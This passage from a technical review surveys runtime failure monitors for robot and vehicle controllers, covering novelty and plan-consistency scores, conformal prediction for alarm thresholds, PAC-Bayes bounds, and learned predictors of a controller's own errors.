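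Random network distillation computes a novelty score from two networks. The first has random weights that never change. Engineers train the second to copy the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs. It tends to be small on observations similar to the training data and larger on unfamiliar ones, where the second network hasn't been trained to match the first. Computing the score takes only one pass through each network, but engineers have to train the second one beforehand, and the result can depend on how they design the pair.

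The likelihood score and random network distillation were the strongest candidates in FAIL-Detect, a framework by Xu and colleagues. FAIL-Detect turns the policy's latest observations and planned actions into one score and compares it with a threshold that varies over the run. The researchers tested seven scores that they had devised or adapted from other fields, plus two from rival monitors. They used four simulated manipulation tasks, with and without a camera being bumped up 10 centimetres during the run, and also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill.

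The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random would get 50 per cent. The best uncertainty score in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. An operator has to choose a score before knowing which will do best, so should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The likelihood score was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation.

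A novelty alarm on its own also responds to situations that the controller can handle. In tests by Agia, a policy for closing a box with two mobile robots succeeded in 41 per cent of the runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three scores that compared embeddings with those from earlier successful runs flagged every one of these runs, so they caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every success. On the towel and spill tasks, some of the scores in FAIL-Detect also flagged nearly every success under changed conditions when the researchers had set the thresholds only from familiar runs.

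Xu and colleagues partly defend those alarms, arguing that many of the successes under changed conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. They also got better results by setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions, but this requires someone to have foreseen the change and collected runs in it.

Novelty alarms can also miss failures, because policies sometimes fail in familiar conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a policy for pushing a T-shaped block into place failed in 60 per cent of runs with the block it had trained on. Another policy, for sorting blocks into boxes, succeeded in 57 per cent of runs with unfamiliar blocks and box positions.

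### Scatter and consistency of planned actions

Many recent robot policies are generative, so they can produce different plans from the same observation. A monitor can sample a batch of plans and estimate the policy's uncertainty from their distribution. Variance is a poor measure of that uncertainty, because half the plans may go left around an obstacle and half right, and both would work.

Römer and colleagues use entropy, which measures how many distinct options the plans are spread over. For each future time step, they divide the space around the robot's hand into cells and calculate the share p of sampled positions in each cell. The entropy for that step is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the cells, and the score is the sum of these entropies over the steps of the plan. If 16 of 32 samples fall in a cell to the left of an obstacle and 16 in a cell to the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however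 far apart the cells are. If all 32 samples fall in different cells, it is 5 bits. The score is less reliable when the human demonstrations were erratic, because the policy's plans then scatter even in successful runs. This raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more failures.

STAC, developed by Agia with colleagues at Stanford, compares a policy's successive plans. The policy might plan 16 steps, carry out 8 and then plan again. The last 8 steps of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, and the two should roughly match if the policy is handling the task well. Since single plans can differ by chance, STAC draws a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the overlapping parts. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs.

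On the box-closing task, STAC detected 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successes. Unlike the embedding scores, it rarely raised false alarms when the boxes were unfamiliar (7 per cent of successes). On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, it detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

An action-based alarm on its own misses errors that the policy makes confidently. The robot may stop or put an object down in the wrong place while the policy's plans stay almost identical. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44 per cent of failures. Adding a vision-language model, which checked video of the run for signs of progress, raised this to 93 per cent but increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this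 addition suits failures that do no immediate harm.

STAC can also raise an alarm over a reasonable decision. Just before a robot chooses between two objects, half its plans may lead to one and half to the other. Once it has moved towards one, nearly all its plans lead there, so the two batches of plans differ a great deal.

### FIPER

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, combines two scores. The novelty score comes from applying random network distillation to the embedding, and the action score is the entropy of a batch of sampled plans. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, since a policy can often cope with one strange image or one step of scattered plans. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time, so neither an unfamiliar scene nor scattered plans alone will trigger it.

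The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, a robot arm sorted two blocks into boxes of matching colours, an arm placed a block in a target area, and a simple pusher moved the T-shaped block into position. On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To cause more failures, the team changed the sizes and positions of objects and twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist isn't apparent in the first camera images and shows only after the robot has laid down one end of the rope and the rope springs back, so a check before the start would have missed it.

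The team trained the novelty score and set the thresholds on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real task. The results below are averages over the five tasks. The alarm time is measured from the start of the run, as a fraction of the longest run allowed, and covers only failures that the monitor caught.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
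| Likelihood score from FAIL-Detect | 55% | 16% | 0.35 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.42 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 89% | 55% | 0.18 |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 92% | 44% | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| FIPER with a threshold that limits false alarms | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |

FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, against 69 for the likelihood score and 68 for STAC. Across tasks, it ranged from 66 per cent for sorting blocks to 96 per cent for pushing the chair, though each of the two real tasks had only 20 test runs. The 78 per cent comes from a sensitive threshold without a statistical guarantee. With a threshold designed to limit false alarms, FIPER raised its alarms later but caught more failures than the likelihood score at the same false-alarm rate. This suggests that combining the scores adds information rather than just making the monitor more sensitive.

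Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds prevents many false alarms. When the researchers let either score trigger the alarm, with the same sensitive thresholds, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of the successes. With stricter thresholds, the either-score rule caught 93 per cent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 57 per cent. The researchers still suggest this stricter version where a failure could injure someone.

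FIPER misses confident errors because it requires both scores to be high. If a robot makes consistent plans to do the wrong thing in an unfamiliar scene, only the novelty score rises and FIPER gives no alarm. It would probably miss the roadworks example for this reason, even if the novelty score were high. FIPER's high catch rate shows that most failures in these five tasks involved both unfamiliar observations and scattered plans, but failures elsewhere may not.

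A false-alarm rate of 35 per cent would also be hard to tolerate in service. If a controller failed in 20 of 1,000 runs, FIPER at these rates would catch about 18 failures and raise 343 false alarms. The false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary conditions, because the researchers made most of the test runs unusual. They say that the accuracy may be too low for a robot on an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

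### Why the comparisons disagree

STAC had a balanced accuracy of over 90 per cent on the T-shaped block in Agia's tests. Römer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent on recordings from the same project. They replaced STAC's running total with a sliding window and averaged the results over ten threshold settings, so the difference probably reflects how each team set up the monitor.

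The running total seems to improve STAC's accuracy but delays the alarm. Xu and colleagues found that in nearly all their simulated settings, STAC raised its alarms only after a successful run would normally have ended. Römer and colleagues explain that failed runs last longer, so their totals keep growing until they cross the limit. A simple timer might catch many of the same failures. Xu and colleagues also left STAC out of their experiments on real robots because it was too slow, needing 1.45 seconds of computing per step in their tests, compared with about 0.04 for the likelihood score.

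FIPER's own comparison has a similar weakness. The team chose each method's window length and type of threshold by how well it did on the same five tasks, which makes all the results look better than they would on a new task. FIPER's windows were 25 and 50 planning steps long, but a chair-pushing run lasts at most 22, so on that task its sliding windows were running totals too, although FIPER compares them with a threshold for the same moment in the run.

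These detection times don't show the lead time between an alarm and a failure. An alarm 30 per cent of the way through a run may come well before the robot drops a block or just after it does.

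## Setting alarm thresholds with conformal prediction

The monitors in the previous section raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Adjusting the threshold by hand until it works well on recorded runs gives no assurance about new ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates the threshold from a fairly small number of recorded runs and limits the rate of one kind of error, however well or badly the score works.

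*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The paper mostly uses it to attach a set of possible answers to a prediction. An image classifier that can't identify an animal for certain returns several labels, and the correct one is among them with a probability the user chooses, such as 90 per cent. A monitor needs only the threshold from this procedure.

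### The procedure and why it works

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a developer wants alarms in at most a fraction e of successful runs.

1. Train the controller and the score on one set of data.
2. Record n further successful runs and compute one score for each, with higher scores for more unusual runs. These are the calibration scores.
3. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest.
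4. Use the score with rank k = ⌈(1 − e)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Raise an alarm if a new run's score is above the threshold.

The probability of an alarm in a new successful run is then at most e. For this bound to hold, the new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. Runs drawn independently under the same conditions are exchangeable.

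To prove this, we rank the new run's score together with the n old ones. If the runs are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − e)(n + 1), this probability is at least 1 − e.

The proof makes no assumption about what the score measures, but a poorly chosen score gives a poor monitor. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The calibration runs must also be separate from the training runs. A novelty score, for example, tends to be lower on runs it was trained on, so a threshold based on those runs would be too low and cause too many false alarms.

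### From one moment to a whole run

A monitor that checks a run 200 times has 200 chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, only about one successful run in 28,000 would finish without a false alarm. Successive checks are closely related, however, because each state of the robot follows from the last. Agia notes that this complicates any analysis that treats the steps of a run as separate data points.

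The usual solution is to calibrate on the highest score that each run reaches. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum is above the threshold, so a limit on the maximum covers the whole run. Only complete runs have to be exchangeable, not the moments within them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses run maxima, with a separate threshold for each task, set so that about 90 per cent of the calibration runs stay below it.

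Römer and colleagues call this approach simple but conservative. If a robot's score always rises sharply when the gripper closes, the threshold has to be above that peak, and the monitor won't raise an alarm for an equally high score during a normally calm phase. They also describe a threshold that changes over time. The developer averages the score at each moment over some of the calibration runs. For each remaining run, the developer finds the score's largest scaled deviation from that average, then applies the ranking procedure to these values. The guarantee still covers a whole run, but the developer has to divide the calibration data between the two steps.

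### An example with 50 runs

A developer has 50 successful runs and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. The rank is 0.95 × 51 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 runs' maximums, which is the second largest. A new successful run exceeds it with probability 2/51, or about 3.9 per cent.

Some monitors leave out the "+ 1", which accounts for the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves it out and therefore describes its error level as approximate. Without it, the threshold in the example would be the 48th smallest maximum and the average false-alarm rate would be 5.9 per cent, above the limit.

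The 3.9 per cent is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the developer might have recorded. Each set gives a different threshold with its own true false-alarm rate. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that, for continuous scores, the share of successful runs below the threshold follows a Beta distribution, which here is Beta(49, 2). The true false-alarm rate is therefore between 0.7 and 9.1 per cent for nine in ten calibration sets. A developer who does everything correctly still has a 28 per cent chance of a rate above the 5 per cent limit, and about a 3 per cent chance of one above 10 per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution.

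The false-alarm rate varies more between calibration sets when each has fewer runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs per task with a 5 per cent limit, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 runs' maximum scores. In theory, the average false-alarm rate is then exactly 5 per cent, but about one calibration set in seven gives a rate above 10 per cent. Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that works with this limit. With 18, the required rank would be higher than the number of scores, and only a monitor that never raised an alarm would be certain to stay within the limit.

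### Limiting misses takes recorded failures

Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but not misses. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every failure. To limit misses, the developer has to calibrate on failed runs, choosing the threshold so that at most a fraction e of new failures raise no alarm.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2023) applies conformal prediction to driver warnings. A program predicts where nearby road users will move, and a monitor computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. The monitor compares this score with those from recorded situations that turned out to be dangerous, and warns the driver unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of those past situations.

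The number of recorded failures determines how low the miss limit can be. With n failures, the standard procedure can't guarantee an average miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 per cent needs at least 99 failures. Luo and colleagues recommend about one and a half times the minimum to keep false alarms down, which gives 29 failures for a 5 per cent limit and 149 for 1 per cent. They also prove that a monitor that relies only on the ranking of scores needs a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)e to guarantee a miss limit of e. With 30 failures and a 1 per cent limit, such a monitor would raise false alarms in at least 69 per cent of safe situations.

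The researchers tested the method on two collections of recorded traffic, using roughly 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration. They counted a situation as dangerous if another road user came too close, which is much more common than a crash. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false-alarm rate on the recordings from Boston and Singapore was well below 1 per cent. For a robot gripper, a 5 per cent limit on misses gave 5 per cent misses and 11 per cent false alarms. Raising the limit to 10 per cent gave 10 per cent misses but cut false alarms to 4 per cent. When the researchers replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95 per cent.

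Failures of a safe plant or power grid are harder to collect than close approaches in traffic. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs needs about 99,000 runs to produce 99 failures. A plant with one serious failure every two years would take almost two centuries to produce that many, and its operators would have replaced the controller long before then. Developers can instead provoke failures or generate them in a simulator. Luo and colleagues point out that the proportion of failures in the calibration data doesn't matter, because the threshold depends only on the failures. But the provoked or simulated failures have to resemble the ones that will occur in service.

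### Learning from a person who stops unsafe runs

Sometimes nobody can define failure precisely enough for a program to recognise it. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The monitor stores the final state of each stopped run and later raises an alarm when the robot enters a state that is close to one of these, relative to its distance from states in safe runs.

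Split conformal prediction would require the researchers to set aside some of the 25 or so stopped runs for calibration, leaving even fewer as examples of danger. They prove that they can instead use every stopped run for both purposes. To get the threshold, they measure how close each stored state is to the nearest other stored state, relative to the safe states, and rank these values. With 25 stopped runs, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee on average is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent.

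The miss guarantee extends to whole runs without using a maximum. An alarm at any point counts as a detection, so the probability of missing an unsafe run can't be higher than the probability of missing its final state. However, an alarm that comes only at the moment when the person would have stopped the run still satisfies this guarantee. The alarm gives lead time only if the person stops runs early or the developer stores a state from some time before the failure.

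In one simulation, a four-rotor drone crashed in 52 per cent of runs because its planner didn't know about four obstacles. With a monitor calibrated on 25 crashes and a miss limit of 20 per cent, it had no collisions in 50 test runs. In another simulation, a neural network flew a drone towards a gate using camera images. A researcher watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The team calibrated monitors on 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, and repeated this with 20 random selections. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit with every image-compression method. The simplest compression methods gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same small data set.

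### A monitor for test pilots

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft responds. Because the aircraft's exact properties are still uncertain, a manoeuvre can unexpectedly exceed a safety limit, and the pilot needs a clear signal to abort before that happens. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor to give this signal at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reaches the limit.

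Members of the US Air Force's test pilot school supplied a simplified mathematical model of an aircraft's sideways and rolling motion. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The researchers counted a flight as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration due to gravity. They drew the aircraft's properties at random from a plausible range and repeated the simulation until they had 50 unsafe flights, keeping the safe ones too.

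For each unsafe flight, the researchers went back to 0.25 seconds before it reached the limit and took the three most recent sets of measurements, spaced 0.05 seconds apart. These include the aircraft's motion and the positions of its control surfaces. A linear formula, fitted to the safe flights, predicts the measurements 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor's score is the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example, minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means the flight looks dangerous. The researchers set the alert threshold from the scores of the 50 unsafe flights, comparing each with the other 49.

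The pilot sees a number from 0 to 1 and aborts if it reaches the chosen miss limit, for example 0.05. The number is a p-value, which pilots could easily mistake for the probability of an accident. A reading of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of the recorded unsafe flights, a quarter of a second before they reached the limit, looked at least as safe as the current flight does now. In the researchers' examples, the number stayed at its minimum throughout a safe flight, but in an unsafe one it rose as the flight approached the limit and peaked around the intended alert time.

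The team built the monitor ten times, each time with 50 new unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. They counted a miss if the monitor hadn't given an alert by 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the safety limit. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen bound. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than versions that left out the prediction or used only the current sideways acceleration. A simpler monitor, which predicted the sideways acceleration and checked how close it was to the limit, did at least as well. Its measured miss rate was slightly above the bound, which the researchers attribute to the small number of repetitions. The more general monitor would be more useful where the aircraft can't check a safety limit directly in flight, for example because calculating the structural loads would take too long.

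The study involved no pilot or real aircraft, so it doesn't show that 0.25 seconds is enough time to notice the alert and abort. Feldman and colleagues could require an earlier alert with the same miss limit, but predictions further ahead would be less accurate, so the monitor would probably interrupt more safe flights. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft's properties are another random draw from the range used in the simulation. Test flights take place because those properties are uncertain, and the guarantee would not apply to an aircraft outside the range.

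### Confidence in a single threshold

A developer normally sets one threshold from one calibration set, so an error limit that holds on average over many possible calibration sets may be of little use. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, tested conformal prediction on a simple artificial problem with a 5 per cent limit. The average error rate met the limit, but many individual calibration sets produced monitors that exceeded it.

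The driving experiments support the same conclusion. With a limit of 6 per cent, miss rates across 100 random divisions of the data had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, calculated from the variance Luo and colleagues report. That is more than half the limit, although they describe the variation as very low.

Farid and colleagues propose an alternative based on PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The developer trains a neural network to predict failures and obtains an error bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent, for the one data set actually collected. The method works with a probability distribution over the network's weights. The developer first fixes a starting distribution using separate data, then adjusts it using N new environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average error is at most

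average error on the N environments + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where D measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the starting one. The second term shrinks slowly as N grows. Even if D were zero, with δ at 1 per cent it would add 27 percentage points for 50 environments and 2.2 points for 10,000.

For a drone avoiding obstacles, the team used 10,000 simulated environments for the starting distribution and another 10,000 for the adjustment. With randomly placed obstacles, the drone's policy crashed in 25.3 per cent of simulated runs. The failure predictor's measured error rate was 10.1 per cent, below the guaranteed maximum of 12.8 per cent. With some obstacles hidden behind others, the policy crashed in 51.4 per cent of runs, and the predictor's measured error rate was 12.5 per cent, below the guaranteed maximum of 15.4 per cent. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor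 flagged all 11 runs that would have ended in a crash and raised three false alarms in the other 19.

These percentages count misses and false alarms together, which can mislead when failures are rare. In the artificial problem, if at least 87.5 per cent of runs succeed, the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms.

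PAC-Bayes theory is useful when the developer wants to train a failure predictor and bound its error with the same data. A developer who already has a score and only needs a threshold can get a similar assurance with less work by choosing a stricter rank. In the 50-run example, using the second-largest maximum gives 72 per cent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. Using the largest raises that confidence to 92 per cent. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a general method of this kind.

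The same approach works for misses. If the threshold is set so that the monitor just catches the least suspicious of n recorded failures, its true miss rate exceeds e with probability (1 − e)ⁿ for continuous scores. The table compares the fewest failures needed for the standard guarantee with the fewest needed for 95 per cent confidence in a single threshold.

| Limit on the miss rate | Failures needed for the average guarantee | Failures needed for 95% confidence |
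|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Luo and colleagues' formula, ln(1/δ)/(2e²), gives a much higher number, about 15,000 failures for a 1 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence. It comes from a general-purpose inequality that is very loose for rare events, whereas the figures in the table come from an exact calculation. Even the exact figure, 299 failures, is more than most operators of safety-critical systems will have.

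### Averages over situations

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose one run in ten takes place at night. A monitor with false-alarm rates of 1 per cent by day and 41 per cent at night meets a 5 per cent limit overall, but operators on the night shift would soon stop trusting it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) notes that with finite calibration data, no method can guarantee the limit in every situation without further assumptions about the data.

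A partial remedy is to calibrate separately for day and night, or for any other groups the developer can name in advance. Each group then needs at least 19 successful runs of its own for a 5 per cent false-alarm limit, or 99 failed runs for a 1 per cent miss limit. Colombo instead derives bounds on how uneven the error rates can be. The simplest bound uses Markov's inequality. If the average false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, the rate can reach 50 per cent in at most one situation in ten.

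Errors can also cluster in time. Luo and colleagues guarantee a low probability of a miss in each dangerous situation, but one miss may make another more likely. This hardly matters to a driver who will have at most one serious collision in a lifetime, but it matters more to a company with a large fleet, because many of its cars could miss the same kind of danger on the same day.

### When conditions change

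The most serious objection is that people need alarms most when something has changed, and a change can make new runs unlike the calibration runs, which breaks the assumption of exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says conformal guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment because of changes in the surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor on familiar tasks, uses it on new ones, and reports that scores in successful runs looked similar on both. That is encouraging but not a guarantee, and for some of the scores in FAIL-Detect, thresholds from familiar runs did not carry over to changed conditions.

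This is a bigger problem for misses than for false alarms, because a new kind of failure may look nothing like the recorded ones. The limit on false alarms keeps the monitor from bothering operators under ordinary conditions, and extra alarms under unusual conditions may be acceptable.

Feldman and colleagues, in their work on human feedback, tested this with the quadcopter by changing which obstacles it tended to hit. When a quarter or half of the calibration runs started on one side of the room, the miss rate stayed near the 5 per cent limit however often the test runs started there. When no calibration runs started on that side, the miss rate rose sharply as such starts became more common. The monitor therefore remained reliable when the frequency of each kind of failure changed, provided the calibration runs included examples of each.

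Acting on the monitor's results can change how a system fails. When the researchers altered the quadcopter's planner to avoid the states that the monitor had flagged as dangerous, the quadcopter still crashed in 32 per cent of runs, mostly near the corners of obstacles. The recorded crashes came from the old planner and did not represent the new one's failures. A developer who retrains or modifies a controller in response to alarms should therefore recalibrate the monitor.

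Developers can check for a change by ranking each new successful run's score among the scores of all earlier successful runs. If the runs are exchangeable, each rank is equally likely, and the chance of five runs in a row landing in the top tenth is about 1 in 100,000. Such a streak is strong evidence of a change, but it takes several runs to appear, so this check can't protect the first runs after the change.

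Some versions of conformal prediction weaken the exchangeability assumption by giving more weight to the calibration runs that best match current conditions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops the theory for weights chosen in advance, for example to favour recent runs. With these weights, the guarantee gets weaker the more the heavily weighted runs differ from the new one. If the developer knows exactly how the mix of conditions has changed, weights can restore the full guarantee, as long as scores under each condition have the same distribution as before.

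Weights can't replace missing data, however. Suppose 10 of 50 successful calibration runs took place in the rain, and all future runs will be in the rain. Only those 10 should count, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5 per cent limit. If none of the runs took place on ice, weighting can't produce a threshold for ice.

Adaptive versions adjust the threshold during operation. With a 5 per cent false-alarm limit, the monitor could raise its threshold by 0.95 units after each false alarm and lower it by 0.05 units after each successful run without an alarm. These steps cancel out when one successful run in twenty has a false alarm. If the scores stay within a fixed range, the long-run false-alarm rate approaches 5 per cent no matter how conditions change, so the runs need not be exchangeable.

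But the method requires a record of which alarms were false, and this is usually uncertain after a handover. It also guarantees only a long-run average error rate, so the rate may be high just after a change. If successful runs become more unusual, the threshold rises to keep false alarms at 5 per cent, which can make the monitor miss more failures. A version that limits missed failures would have to adjust its threshold after failures it had missed, which may be unacceptable in a plant or an aircraft.

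Robust versions assume that conditions will change by no more than a stated amount. One measure of change is the total variation distance d, the most that any event's probability can differ between the old and new conditions. The probability of a false alarm can therefore rise by at most d. A developer who wants a 5 per cent limit and allows for a d of 3 per cent calibrates for 2 per cent. With 50 runs, the threshold is then the largest of the 50 maxima. If d could be 5 per cent or more, this method gives no usable threshold. The developer also has to choose d before the change, without data from the new conditions.

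## Models trained to predict a controller's own errors

Uncertainty scores measure how unusual an observation is or how much a controller's plans vary, which may not be related to failure. A more direct approach is to run the controller many times, label where it failed, and train a second model to predict those labels. The second model's input is either the controller's observations or the numbers the controller computes internally. In operation, a high output triggers a warning, a safer manoeuvre or a handover. Roboticists often call this introspection, although the second model is usually a separate network. Farid and colleagues' failure predictor for a drone is one example.

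This approach can catch errors that disagreement between networks misses. In the earlier roadworks example, five steering networks all followed old markings off the road, so their disagreement stayed low. If the recordings include several failures of this kind, a second model can learn that the controller often fails where old markings appear next to traffic cones.

### Early versions for a drone and a car

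In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues tried the method on a small drone that flew through a forest using one forward-facing camera. Software estimated the distance to the trees from the video, and a planner chose among 78 possible five-metre paths. To avoid labelling images by hand, the researchers added a stereo camera, whose two lenses let it measure distance more reliably. They used its measurements to label each image with the share of paths that the single-camera software had correctly judged clear or blocked.

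The team trained the model on 50,000 of the 60,000 images they collected in summer and winter. They held back continuous stretches of video for testing, because a random selection would have put nearly identical frames in both sets. The second model takes the current image and the apparent motion between recent frames, and returns a score from 0 to 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone interrupted its plan and moved in a straight line without turning for up to three seconds. The researchers chose these manoeuvres because they knew sudden rotation and glare made the software fail.

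With this system, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, or about 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres per second. Daftry and colleagues report that this was significantly further than an earlier single-camera controller flew, especially among dense trees. They had no reference measurements during these flights, so they could not check how many alarms were correct. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra manoeuvres themselves.

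The researchers also compared the second model with the vision software's own confidence estimate. They discarded the images that each method ranked as least reliable and measured the distance errors in the rest. The remaining errors were smaller with the second model's ranking, and the same was true for two other programs for estimating distance. An inaccurate program's own confidence estimate was barely better than chance, because it came from the same unreliable calculation.

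Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to predict the failures of a driving network, which sets a car's speed and steering angle from video. They divided about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. They used separate data for the predictor because a network makes unusually few errors on the examples it learned from.

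The researchers counted a failure whenever the network's speed or steering-wheel angle differed from the human driver's by at least a set amount. The predictor estimated whether this would happen now or within the next two seconds. The researchers then handed the riskiest quarter of driving time to the human driver and compared the result with handovers at regular intervals.

| Difference that counts as a failure | Safety gain over regular handovers | Implied fall in failures |
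|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees or 2 km/h | 19% | 37% |
| 7 degrees or 3 km/h | 65% | 54% |
| 10 degrees or 5 km/h | 154% | 70% |

The figures in the last column are calculated, not reported, on the assumptions that regular handovers remove a quarter of the failures and that the safety gain is the ratio of the failures remaining with regular handovers to those remaining with the predictor. A gain of 2.54 would leave about 30 per cent of the failures (75 per cent divided by 2.54), a fall of 70 per cent. The predictor also did better than a score based on Monte Carlo dropout.

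The driving network didn't know the car's route, so some of these failures were only disagreements with the driver about which way to go at an intersection. None was a crash. A predictor trained on such labels learns to raise alarms over harmless choices. The test also used recordings, so it assumed that the driver could take over instantly and would always drive correctly.

Companies that test automated cars could use safety drivers' takeovers as labels to train a model that predicts the controller's errors. But Zhou and colleagues found that some takeovers have nothing to do with the controller failing.

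### Detectors that use a robot's internal features

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, predicts failure from the numbers a vision-language-action model computes internally before it produces an action. The detector can be a small network because the robot's model has already processed the images. One detector can cover many tasks.

Developers usually know only whether a whole run succeeded. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, SAFE applies that result to every step, so it labels the normal beginning of a failed run as failure too. In the failed runs that the paper analysed, this normal beginning made up on average 40 per cent of the run with the robot model OpenVLA and 48 per cent with another, π0. GPT-5.2 estimated from videos when each failure began, and human raters agreed with it in 91 per cent of their ratings.

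Hide-and-Seek, the paper's proposed detector, also needs only one label per run, but its training uses two comparisons that allow for failed runs that begin normally. The first applies a penalty unless the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. If a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, a successful run peaks at 0.3, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training reduces this penalty by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's.

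The second comparison takes the sharpest rise in score within the failed run, here from 0.2 to 0.8, as the start of the failure. The average score from that point on should exceed the average before it by another margin. Here the averages are 0.75 and 0.15, so a margin of 0.2 gives no penalty. In the experiments with OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 42 per cent of the way through the run, close to GPT-5.2's estimate of 40 per cent.

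The researchers trained the detector on 210 runs of seven of the ten simulated tasks in LIBERO-10, a standard set, and held back the other three. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 85 per cent on familiar tasks and 83 per cent on new ones, compared with 82 and 78 per cent for the better version of SAFE. With π0, it was 89 per cent on both, compared with 87 and 80 per cent. On a real robot arm, it scored 91 per cent on a new task with cubes and 97 per cent on a new kitchen task, though each figure comes from only 40 runs.

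The detector takes about a millisecond per step. When the researchers generated several plans at each decision and used the detector to choose the one with the lowest failure score, π0's success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent.

### Predicting the result of a planned action

The camera image can still look normal just before a robot knocks over a cup. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the risk after the planned action as well as the present risk.

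ReAP first trains a network on successful and failed runs to compress the camera images into 256 numbers and turn those into a risk score. The target score is zero throughout a successful run. In a failed run, it rises steadily from zero at the start to one at the end, so early moments count less as failure. A second network uses the 256 numbers and the robot's next planned actions, usually ten, to predict what the numbers will be after those actions. ReAP scores this prediction in the same way and raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is above its threshold.

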